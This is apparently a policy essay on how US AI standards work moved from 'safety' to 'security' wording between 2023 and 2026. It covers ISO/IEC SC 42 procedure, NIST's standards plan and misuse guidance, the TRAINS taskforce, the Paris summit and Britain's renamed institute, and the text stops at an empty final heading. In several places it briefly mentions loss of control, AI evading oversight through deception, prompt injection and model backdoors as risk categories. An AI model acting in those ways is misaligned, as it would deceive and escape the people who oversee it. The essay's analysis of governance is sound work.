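# From AI safety to AI security: how the United States changed its language and priorities in AI standards work, 2023 to 2026

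## Who speaks for the United States in AI standards work

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are published documents that set common terms, test methods or management requirements. They let developers, buyers and regulators in different countries mean the same thing when they call a system tested or a risk managed. The United States helps write them through several channels, and since 2023 the Biden and Trump administrations have described the purpose of that work in different words. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that does measurement science and supports standards work. The Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn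 2026. Over the same years, "security" replaced "safety" in much of the government's official language.

It is harder to tell whether the new language changed what Americans promote abroad, especially on frontier risk. Frontier risk is severe harm that the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier AI") could cause or enable, such as cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Renaming an agency does not by itself change a vote in an international committee, because the agency usually does not hold the vote.

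### From proposal to published standard

Most AI standards are voluntary consensus standards. "Voluntary" means that nobody has to follow them, although a standard can become binding once policymakers refer to it in regulation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) notes. "Consensus" describes how people write them. In the United States, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust suits if their procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus (quoted in Contreras, 2019).

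A 1995 law tells federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would conflict with other law or be impractical. When OMB, the White House budget office, revised Circular A-119, the federal policy on standards, in 2016, it said it aimed to minimise agencies' reliance on standards unique to government. An administration that wants an AI standard therefore normally has to persuade a private committee to write it.

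The main such committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which the standards organisations ISO and IEC set up jointly in 2017. Each country has one vote, cast by its national body. By November 2024 the committee had published 33 standards, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). They included a vocabulary, guidance on risk management and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Few dealt specifically with frontier AI. ISO and IEC mostly wait for members to propose topics, so a subject such as biological weapons enters the programme only if someone proposes it and enough countries agree to work on it.

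Under the rules that ISO/IEC (2026) now apply, the main steps are these:

1. **Proposal.** A national body, or one of a few other eligible proposers, submits a new work item proposal with at least an outline of the text and a candidate to lead the project. The committee's participating members (P-members, who must vote) decide by correspondence, normally within 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee with 17 or more P-members at least five of the supporters must also nominate experts. A vote against does not count without a written reason.
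2. **Working draft.** A working group of experts writes the text. P-members appoint the experts, who then act in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies send comments, normally over eight weeks, and the committee revises the text until the chair judges that consensus exists.
4. **Enquiry draft.** All national bodies, including those outside the committee, have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
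5. **Final draft.** A last six-week vote applies the same thresholds, and nobody may make technical changes any more. The chair can skip this vote if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical change.

Consensus here means general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and sustained opposition is not a veto. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition counts as sustained, so they have influence over a contested draft even though the chair has no vote.

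The process is slow, which matters for dating any American change of course. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though they can extend that limit once by up to 12 months. A project that began in the second half of 2023 could still be in drafting when the center took its second new name. One that began just after the June 2025 renaming need not reach its final vote until the middle of 2028.

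### The American seat in each body

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation that represents the United States in ISO and IEC, holds the American vote in SC 42. A technical advisory group of interested American parties studies the drafts and decides the national position for ANSI. INCITS, an ANSI-accredited committee for information technology standards, runs the group for SC 42. ANSI (2025) still listed it as administrator in October 2025.

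Companies dominate the group. In April 2024, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed about forty members, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, IBM, Intel, Lockheed Martin and John Deere. Some are American arms of foreign firms, such as Nokia of America and Futurewei, a Huawei subsidiary. Five are federal bodies: NIST, the National Security Agency, the Food and Drug Administration, and the Departments of State and Homeland Security. Another member, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, is a non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but it may be incomplete. It also omits Google, and a Google employee was the group's vice chair a month later. The other officers in May 2024, according to INCITS's *AI* page, came from Microsoft, Accenture and CertientAI.

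NIST is thus one member among many in the group that forms the American position. Its staff bring technical authority, and the group can draw on drafts they write at NIST, but they cannot dictate a vote. Federal participation may have been thinner than the group wanted. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Standards*, slides he presented as the group's chair, Israni (2024) wrote that NIST, the NSA, the FDA and the Defense Department took an active part in SC 42, but he also asked for more participation by agency staff.

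When SC 42 meets, ANSI requires the advisory group to name a head of delegation, who speaks for all the American delegates. Americans also hold two of the committee's central posts, with ANSI listed by ISO as the secretariat and Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. ISO/IEC require chairs, secretariats, project leaders and the convenors who run working groups to set national positions aside, so neither post may be used to push American policy. In the November 2024 list by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's parent committee, Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China each ran one of the five main working groups. The United States ran the group on data, and Ireland ran the group on trustworthiness, where most safety questions would naturally belong.

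In the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the members are governments. The State Department therefore leads the US delegation, and companies and other agencies contribute under that lead. A US position there is the government's position, unlike a US vote in SC 42. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* describes the ITU as the more politicised setting. It reports that several important participants, including some major US companies, dropped out after complaints about weak procedures and politically motivated proposals. A company that dislikes the ITU will tend to take its AI work to SC 42, where it can sit in the advisory group itself.

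International AI summits and the network of government AI testing institutes, which began in November 2024, do not hold ballots of national bodies. Political appointees speak for the United States at the summits, and the center does so in the network alongside its superiors; the Commerce and State Departments jointly hosted the network's first meeting.

White House instructions therefore reach these bodies at different speeds. The President's appointees can change a summit speech overnight and the center's name within weeks. They can instruct the State Department before an ITU conference. In SC 42 they can instruct NIST, but NIST must then persuade Microsoft, Intel and other participants, which have their own reasons for wanting or not wanting a standard. If the change in vocabulary had effects, they should appear first at summits and last in SC 42.

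### What "safety" and "security" cover

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, including accidents, unintended behaviour, loss of control and, in broad uses, social harms such as bias. Israni's slides list safety separately from bias, privacy and security, which gives the word a fairly narrow meaning. Engineers in SC 42 use an even narrower term, functional safety, for the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control functions working correctly, as when an AI component decides when to stop a press.

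AI security has three senses, and official documents seldom announce which one is in play:

- protecting AI systems from attack;
- limiting AI capabilities that threaten national security;
- guarding against adversaries' AI systems.

Some AI security work defends the model. People working on dangerous capabilities see the model itself as the hazard, whoever built it. Concerns about adversaries' systems depend on who built them. Six topics that recur in US policy fall into these categories as follows.

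| Topic | Does "safety" cover it? | Does "security" cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias: unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people | Yes, in broad uses | No |
| Prompt injection: hostile instructions hidden in material that a system reads, which it then follows | Yes, as unintended behaviour | Yes, as an attack on an AI system |
| Biological weapons uplift: help from a model that brings such a weapon within someone's reach | Yes | Yes, as a dangerous capability |
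| Cyber capability: a model's skill at breaking into computer systems | Yes | Yes, as a dangerous capability and, in a rival's hands, as an adversary's system |
| Loss of control | Yes, centrally | Only by extension |
| Backdoors in foreign models: concealed behaviour that a trigger sets off | Weakly | Yes, as an adversary's system and, if an outsider planted the backdoor, as an attack |

Prompt injection, biological uplift and cyber capability can each be classed as a safety or a security issue, so an official can rename a programme on any of them without changing its tests. In November 2024, the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, formed a taskforce with other agencies to test advanced models for national security risks. ANSI lists these as nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks.

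Bias and loss of control are more likely to be dropped when the focus moves from safety to security. Bias doesn't fall under any sense of security, so an agency that stops using the word "safety" loses its usual reason for working on it. The case for keeping loss of control is stronger, because a system that escapes its operators and attacks a power grid does the same damage as a hostile state, and the ability to act without supervision can be classed as a dangerous capability like any other. But evaluators measure uplift by testing what a malicious person could get out of a model, whereas they study loss of control by testing what the model does when nobody means any harm. A programme concerned only with adversaries has no particular reason to run the second kind of test. A turn to security would probably add work on foreign backdoors.

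Describing a problem as one of security rather than safety can also change which Americans work on it. SC 42 has a sister committee, SC 27, for information security, cybersecurity and privacy. *JTC 1 and ISO Entities/U.S. Technical Advisory Groups*, a table published by INCITS, lists INCITS's AI group as the American advisory group for SC 42 and its cybersecurity and privacy group as the one for SC 27. Prompt injection would naturally go to the AI group if framed as a flaw in AI behaviour, but could go to the cybersecurity and privacy group if framed as an attack.

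SC 42 often doesn't use the word "safety" or "security". In 2021 its members agreed to ballot a project on the "controllability" of automated AI systems, and in 2023 they agreed to ballot one on human oversight. Both topics are closely related to loss of control, but a search of the work programme for either word would miss them.

### What outsiders can see

Much of the standards process is public. ISO publishes the title and stage of each project in SC 42's work programme, along with the names of the committee's chair and secretariat. JTC 1 has published lists of convenors with their countries, and summaries of plenary meetings that name newly approved projects. ISO's 2016 *Policy on communication of committee work to external parties and document retention* also lets participants reveal committee resolutions, whether a ballot passed, and which countries sent experts to a working group.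 Norway's standards body still included the policy in a training pack with slides from 2025. Outside SC 42, the public record includes speeches, summit declarations with their lists of signatories, and the plans, guidance and requests for comment that NIST publishes in the United States.

The parts of the standards process that would show what the United States pressed for are mostly closed to the public. ISO policy forbids participants to disclose how another country voted or to share minutes, working documents or any content from draft standards. ISO and IEC also bar the press from meetings, forbid participants to comment publicly on what others said there, and require the committee manager to destroy any recording once members have approved the minutes. Outsiders have one chance to see a draft, at the enquiry stage, when ISO has its members circulate it to as many national stakeholders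 as possible. The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, counts ISO among the bodies that open drafts to public comment. By then the working group has settled most of the text. Readers usually have to pay for the finished standard.

These rules limit what anyone can infer from the public record. A project title in SC 42's programme shows that enough countries wanted the project, but not who proposed it or how the United States voted. A draft paragraph by an American expert would not establish the US position either, since experts act in a personal capacity and many work for companies with their own interests. Published NIST documents are much better evidence of what the government wanted, but weak evidence of what the advisory group did with it. The policy allows each national body to disclose its own votes, so ANSI could clear up much of this by disclosing the US votes. INCITS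 restricts access to the AI group's annual report for 2024.

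## 2023 to January 2025: the AI Safety Institute and the topics it took abroad

Outsiders cannot see American votes, so a baseline for US priorities has to come from what the government published between October 2023 and January 2025. The two most important documents are from NIST. One is a list of the AI topics on which the United States wanted international standards. The other is guidance for developers on how to keep people from misusing the most capable models. The two overlap very little, so a change in one would not necessarily have changed the other.

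### The order and the institute

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) on 30 October 2023. One sentence in its opening section lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, then displaced workers and stifled competition, and finally risks to national security. "Safety" had a broad meaning from the start, covering both social harms and national security.

The order also defines the models that worried the administration most, which it calls dual-use foundation models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) quotes the definition in full. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.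 The order gives three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The last item, which is close to loss of control, had the same standing as biological weapons in the order but not in the work that followed.

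The order gave the Commerce Department two instructions that bear on standards. Section 4.1 called for guidelines to help developers with red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Section 11(b) called for the plan that NIST published in 2024 as *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*. The order also instructed the government to promote AI safety and security principles "with other nations, including our competitors", wording broad enough to include China.

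The AI Safety Institute did the testing side of this work. On 29 August 2024 it announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release, and both sides would research how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement refers to "a range of risk areas" without naming specific hazards, and it does not mention any power to delay a release. New testing agreements followed in 2026.

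### The topics NIST wanted standardised

NIST wrote the standards plan with the State Department and other agencies, published a draft in April 2024 and revised it after 57 comments. ANSI coordinated a response on behalf of the standards community (ANSI, 2024). The plan is meant for companies, universities and civil society as well as agencies.

NIST ranked the topics by how clearly experts saw the need for an international standard, how much global involvement would improve it, how urgently it was needed and whether the science could support it. The ranking was a qualitative judgement, and NIST expected to revisit it.

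| Readiness in July 2024 | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready, at least in part | Terminology; test methods and metrics; the origins of digital content, including AI-generated content; risk management; security and privacy; transparency about systems and data; training data; incident response |
| Needs more science or maturity first | Resource consumption of AI models; conformity assessment (checking that a product or organisation meets a standard); shared test datasets |
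| Needs significant foundational work | Interpretability and explainability; human-AI configuration; hardware performance |

Biological weapons, cyberattack capability and loss of control are not on the list, though several entries come near them. General test methods would apply to biological uplift as well as bias, and NIST wanted agreed terms for red-teaming. But it put red-teaming protocols and the choice of test methods for safety risks, where frontier testing would begin, among the sub-topics that might need further study first. NIST describes "human-AI configuration", which might suggest human oversight, in terms of performance, bias and trust in human-machine teams, and does not mention systems that resist their operators.

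NIST says it is cautious because a standard that runs ahead of the research may prove unhelpful, counterproductive or "even technically incoherent". That explains why frontier risks are missing from the plan's first tier, but not why they are missing from the third, which is for topics that still need basic research. NIST presents the third tier as a set of examples, so the omission is weak evidence of what officials cared about, but the plan contains no frontier-risk agenda.

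The plan does take a broad view of trustworthy AI, which includes a good deal of ordinary security. The security entry covers attacks on AI systems and leaks of their training data, the first of the three senses of AI security. NIST thought tests for bias were ready for standards work because it had already done much of the groundwork. The plan also reaffirms the government's human rights commitments in standards-setting and proposes using foreign aid to bring poorer countries into the committees. A change of government mainly threatened these passages, because the plan says almost nothing about frontier risk.

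American leadership in AI standards was already a goal under the first Trump administration, when NIST (2019) called for an active federal role. The 2024 plan builds on that document.

NIST approved *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* on 25 July 2024. It had 180 days from publication to report to the President on priority actions, so the deadline fell in late January 2025. President Trump rescinded the order behind the plan on 20 January, before the report was due (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). NIST re-issued the plan that April with minor editorial updates (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025).

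### What AI 800-1 asked of developers

The risks missing from the standards plan were in the misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1. The AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024, the same month as the plan, and a second on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The voluntary guidance names CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

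The second draft has seven objectives that cover a model from planning to use. For example, a company planning a model that may turn out to know a lot of biology would, before training, study similar models already in use and forecast what the new one will be able to do. It would then write threat profiles describing who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that person would have to complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. The company would estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat, counting only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond the tools the person already has. A model that only repeats a public textbook would therefore score low, even if its answers look alarming.

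Next, the company decides which safeguards each dangerous capability requires, and protects the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. The draft's strictest provision is that a company relying on secrecy to manage misuse should, if the risk of theft grows, adjust or halt development until that risk is under control.

Testing starts with quick automated checks. If these are inconclusive or point to a risk, the company runs slower, more precise ones. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards, knowing at least as much about the system as a real attacker would. If the remaining risk exceeds the tolerance the company has set for itself, it considers changing or delaying the release. Afterwards it monitors use, promises not to sue outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and publishes transparency reports.

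The institute openly acknowledged that this work was immature. Safeguards often fail when someone rewords a harmful request, and results from simple tests may not hold in realistic conditions. Some of the expertise needed to judge weapons risks is scarce or secret.

Every step in the guidance assumes a malicious person. The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines misuse risk as the risk that someone will deliberately use a model to cause harm, and a footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety. Loss of control therefore appears only in the definition quoted from the executive order. None of the seven objectives includes a test of whether a model deceives its operators without being asked to. The guidance also excludes bias, and the institute refers readers elsewhere for it.

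The Center for Data Innovation responded to the first draft with *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which asked the institute to address systems of several interacting AI models, in which misuse can cascade, and to add a way of reporting incidents after release. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted the institute to label practices as "aspirational" where it could not yet offer technical guidance. The second draft includes a practice on reporting misuse incidents but none on interacting systems. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the draft's main additions as appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, along with more advice for developers of open models.

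NIST apparently never finished AI 800-1. The second comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, still listed no final version that December. NIST has since published two later documents in the series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4.

This matters for standards work because guidelines can form the basis of a standard, as NIST points out in its plan. American experts could have taken a finished AI 800-1 to SC 42 as a starting text on misuse testing. They can still borrow the draft's ideas, but a text that its own agency never adopted carries less weight in a committee.

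### Safety institutes as standards writers

In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed another way to bring frontier safety into international standards. It argues that existing bodies had concentrated on general AI standards, and that the government testing institutes could do better on frontier models because they had technical staff inside government, regular contact with each other and the standing to bring domestic experts together. The paper compares three possible memberships for a standards-writing group on responsiveness (how fast the group can write and revise standards), legitimacy and expertise.

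One option is a group of the ten countries and the European Union that signed the Seoul Declaration at the May 2024 AI summit. It scores high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, since China and others might reject the results. The paper recommends it for safety thresholds and shared tests, which the group could later submit to SC 42. Most institutes, including the British one, which had no standards role, would have needed a wider mandate and more staff.

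A second option brings together the United States and China, with or without the other Seoul signatories. Its scores are middling except on expertise, and the paper describes it as a way to agree on matters such as incident response, where a common baseline might build trust. It would have required strong political backing in Washington, where there was strong suspicion of Chinese involvement in standards bodies. China also had no formal safety institute, though it had comparable bodies.

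The third option is SC 42, with the institutes advising their national bodies. Its broad membership gives it the highest legitimacy. The paper rates it low on speed, and also low on expertise because national bodies are general standards organisations. The expertise rating is hard to reconcile with the American advisory group, which includes Microsoft, Nvidia and the NSA. Industry capture, which the paper also raises, is the better objection, since companies employ many of the group's experts.

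The group of Seoul signatories fit poorly with NIST's plan, a problem the paper does not address. The plan favours open processes and prefers international standards to regional ones, but the group had eleven like-minded members and was neither open nor global. Federal agencies would therefore have had less reason to adopt its output than a standard from ISO and IEC.

The paper also treats NIST's topic list as a useful illustration of what frontier safety needs, which gives the list too much credit. The topics the paper adds from earlier research are closer to those needs: independent outside scrutiny, standard protocols for deploying frontier models, and monitoring of new information about what the models can do.

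The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. This was the list of Seoul signatories with Kenya added and without separate seats for Germany and Italy, but the network was given research and testing to do. According to ANSI, it chose three priorities: the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessment for advanced AI systems. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name.

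The last two could cover frontier risks, but most of the launch money went to other work. SIIA reported that South Korea had pledged $7.2 million over four years for research on synthetic content. The US Agency for International Development gave $3.8 million for work in its partner countries, some of it also on synthetic content. These sums make up nearly all of the "over $11 million" announced in San Francisco.

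### National security before the change of government

On the first day of the San Francisco meeting, the AI Safety Institute announced a second body, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair, MeriTalk reported. The taskforce was to carry out parts of a National Security Memorandum on AI that the White House had issued on 24 October, according to Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders*. The memorandum also required the institute to write guidance on testing and managing the risks of dual-use models, so the second draft of AI 800-1 was partly a national security assignment.

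The taskforce's membership leaned heavily towards defence. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) lists the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the NSA, and the Energy Department and its laboratories. Ten national laboratories joined, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). The taskforce's domains included nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities.

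Security was already part of the United States' work on AI safety before the government changed. The Biden administration used the word "safety" for its institute, its network and its agreements with companies, and it treated bias as part of the subject in the executive order and the standards plan. But the severe harms that its officials listed for testing were national security risks.

| Risk | Standards plan (AI 100-5) | Misuse guidance (AI 800-1) | TRAINS |
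|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | No | Yes, with an appendix on chemical and biological risks | Yes |
| Cyberattacks using AI | No | Yes, with an appendix | Yes, under cybersecurity |
| Loss of control | No | Only in a quoted definition | Not in the published list |
| Attacks on AI systems | Yes | Yes: model theft and evasion of safeguards | Unclear |
| Bias | Yes | No | Not in the published list |
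| AI-generated content | Yes | Mainly sexual images | Not in the published list |

The institute may have tested models for deception or resistance to oversight, since the published TRAINS list ends with "and more" and the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were broad enough to allow such tests. But no American document from these fifteen months proposes loss of control as a subject for an international standard.

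Secrecy probably also kept the weapons work out of the committees. In AI 800-1, the institute assigns the most sensitive misuse risks to government agencies that work in classified settings, and it cautions developers against sharing some threat profiles widely. SC 42 had 39 participating members in August 2024, including China. An American proposal on testing how much AI helps people make biological weapons would have forced the government to decide how much of its knowledge to share with the other 38 members.

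## January to May 2025: the Paris summit and the first changes of wording

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A US Code note, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, places the revocation in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, so it was one item in a long list. Revoking Biden's order did not undo what agencies had already done under it. The AI Safety Institute stayed open, and what happened to its work depended on a second order three days later.

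### Executive Order 14179

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 23 January. It made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" to keep its lead, but he did not define either phrase.

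Trump's order does not mention NIST, standards or AI safety. It uses the general definition of AI in federal law and has no equivalent of Biden's term "dual-use foundation model" or the dangers he listed under it. The second draft of the institute's misuse guidance, published only days earlier, quoted its central definition from Biden's order, which had now been revoked.

Section 5 of Trump's order had the most direct effect on agencies. It told three of his advisers (for science, for AI and crypto, and for national security) to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with or hindered the dominance policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant all available exemptions in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The three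 advisers had 180 days, until late July, to write an action plan.

An agency could defend work on weapons risks in such a review, because national security is one of the order's three purposes. Work on bias against particular groups was harder to defend, because an official could easily class it as a social agenda. This is an inference from the wording, since the order does not list topics to drop.

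Trump later described what he had done more bluntly. In a December order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Vice President JD Vance had already used the verb "paralyze" in Paris.

### Vance's speech in Paris

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The earlier summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, had focused on safety. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

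Vance argued that conferences on new technology tend to be too averse to risk and that AI calls for the opposite attitude. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, adding that it would be won by building power stations and chip factories. Near the end he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which he said could be dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. He allowed that people might think of AI as dangerous, but he treated the danger as depending on who uses it. The comparison does not cover the possibility of people losing control of AI, because a sword does not act by itself.

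Vance objected to foreign regulation. He said that excessive rules could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the screws on its technology companies. His examples were two European Union laws: the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers personal data. He said that small firms either pay endless compliance costs under the GDPR or block European users. Neither law is an AI safety rule, and he did not mention the EU's AI Act by name. He supported international rules that fostered AI instead of strangling it, and invited other countries to follow the American model.

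Vance also questioned companies' motives. He said that established companies often demand the most aggressive regulation, and that governments should ask whether a safety rule such a company requests would benefit the public or the company. He did not discuss standards committees, but his argument applies to them too, since large companies fill much of the American advisory group for SC 42. An official who took the argument seriously would have reason to distrust both a frontier safety standard that those companies proposed and their opposition to one.

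As examples of ideological bias, Vance recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised that AI developed in America would be free of such bias and would never restrict free speech. NIST's standards work covers bias between groups, which is a different idea. A developer who adjusts an image generator to show a wider range of people may correct bias in NIST's sense while introducing it in Vance's.

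Vance's warning about authoritarian states came closest to the language of security. He said such regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that buying their subsidised technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to stop adversaries from acquiring threatening capabilities. He did not name China, but he cited 5G equipment and surveillance cameras. China's vice premier had told the same summit that Beijing wanted to help set global rules for AI (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*).

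Vance's last point was that AI would make workers more productive and not replace them. He added that his approach did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

Vance's speech covered two of the three senses of AI security: protecting American systems from theft and guarding against adversaries' systems. It left out the third, limiting dangerous capabilities in one's own models. Vance did not mention biological weapons or tests of American models, which were the main work of the taskforce that the AI Safety Institute had set up three months earlier, but he did not attack that work either. The speech is good evidence that the administration no longer wanted to present AI abroad as a safety problem, but it gives little evidence of what the administration wanted the institute to test.

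American supporters saw a change of direction. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed a rejection of precautionary regulation. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called the move beyond safety a "much-needed paradigm shift".

### The statement that two governments declined

The summit ended with a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), its six priorities are:

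- wider access to AI;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation without market concentration;
- good effects on work;
- sustainability;
- coordinated international governance.

The signatories also announced a platform for public interest AI and supported an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They backed a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel.

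On safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific hazard they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", meaning false or misleading content. The statement does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Refusing to sign therefore did not mean rejecting any new commitment on frontier risk.

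The Canadian list of signatories has 58 countries, counting the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. China and India signed. SiliconANGLE (2025) counted 60 countries, and AL24 News's *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) reports that the French presidency counted 61. The totals probably differ because of what each list counted and when, since French officials had said more countries might join. Eight of the ten members of the network of AI safety institutes signed; the exceptions were Britain and the United States, which chaired the network.

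The United States and Britain did not immediately explain why they had not signed the summit declaration, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A British government spokesperson later said that the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The United States confirmed its refusal after Vance's speech, which did not mention the declaration. AL24 News attributed both refusals to national interests and concerns about regulation but quoted no official, so its report is weak evidence of the American reasons.

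Vance's speech suggests several likely objections to the statement. He ridiculed European efforts against "so-called misinformation", while the signatories promised to protect information integrity. He wanted more power generation, while they wanted AI that was sustainable for the planet. They also deferred repeatedly to the UN and other international bodies on governance. The word "safe" may have mattered too, but the administration had enough other reasons to refuse that its decision does not show how it regarded safety testing. If the spokesperson's explanation is right, Britain had a different objection and thought the statement included too little about security.

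### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 14 February, three days after the summit, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a comment he shared with Axios (2025) beforehand, he called AI a technology to "supercharge, not suppress". This was close to Vance's tone, but Kyle's account of the institute's work was different.

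The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Fortune (2025) also listed disinformation among the abandoned topics, but the press release does not mention it.

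Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". He told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", according to the written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that its focus had been on security from the start. If so, the British government ended little existing work on bias and mainly ruled out starting any. Kyle gave a further reason in Munich, saying that the institute's staff were scientists and that it was not for them to decide what counted as bias. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with those matters.

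Loss of control stayed in scope, although the press release does not mention it. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". In his letter to the committee chair, he wrote that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Britain's use of "security" therefore covered a system that acts against its operators with no malicious person involved.

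| Topic | Trump's order and Vance's speech | Kyle's renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment of groups | Not discussed | Left to other government programmes |
| Political slant and free speech | A main concern | Outside the institute's remit |
| Biological weapons and AI-enabled cyberattacks | Not discussed | Central |
| Loss of control | Not discussed | Kept |
| Adversaries' AI | A main concern | Tests of models from any country |
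| Relation of risk to growth | Caution threatens growth | Growth depends on managing the risks |

Both governments wanted to stop presenting AI mainly as a safety problem, and neither wanted its institute to work on bias in NIST's sense. They disagreed about political bias. Kyle kept it out of a technical institute's work because it was political, whereas the Trump administration soon asked American researchers to work on it. Richards cited the British renaming as part of the same shift as Vance's speech. This describes the vocabulary fairly, but it leaves out Kyle's view that testing for severe risks would help companies and the public trust the technology.

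Some experts told The Independent, in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the British government was "pivoting away from 'safety'" towards national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among those concerned. On frontier risk, however, the British documents show more continuity than the new name suggests. By June 2026, the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page described the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

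### The consortium agreement

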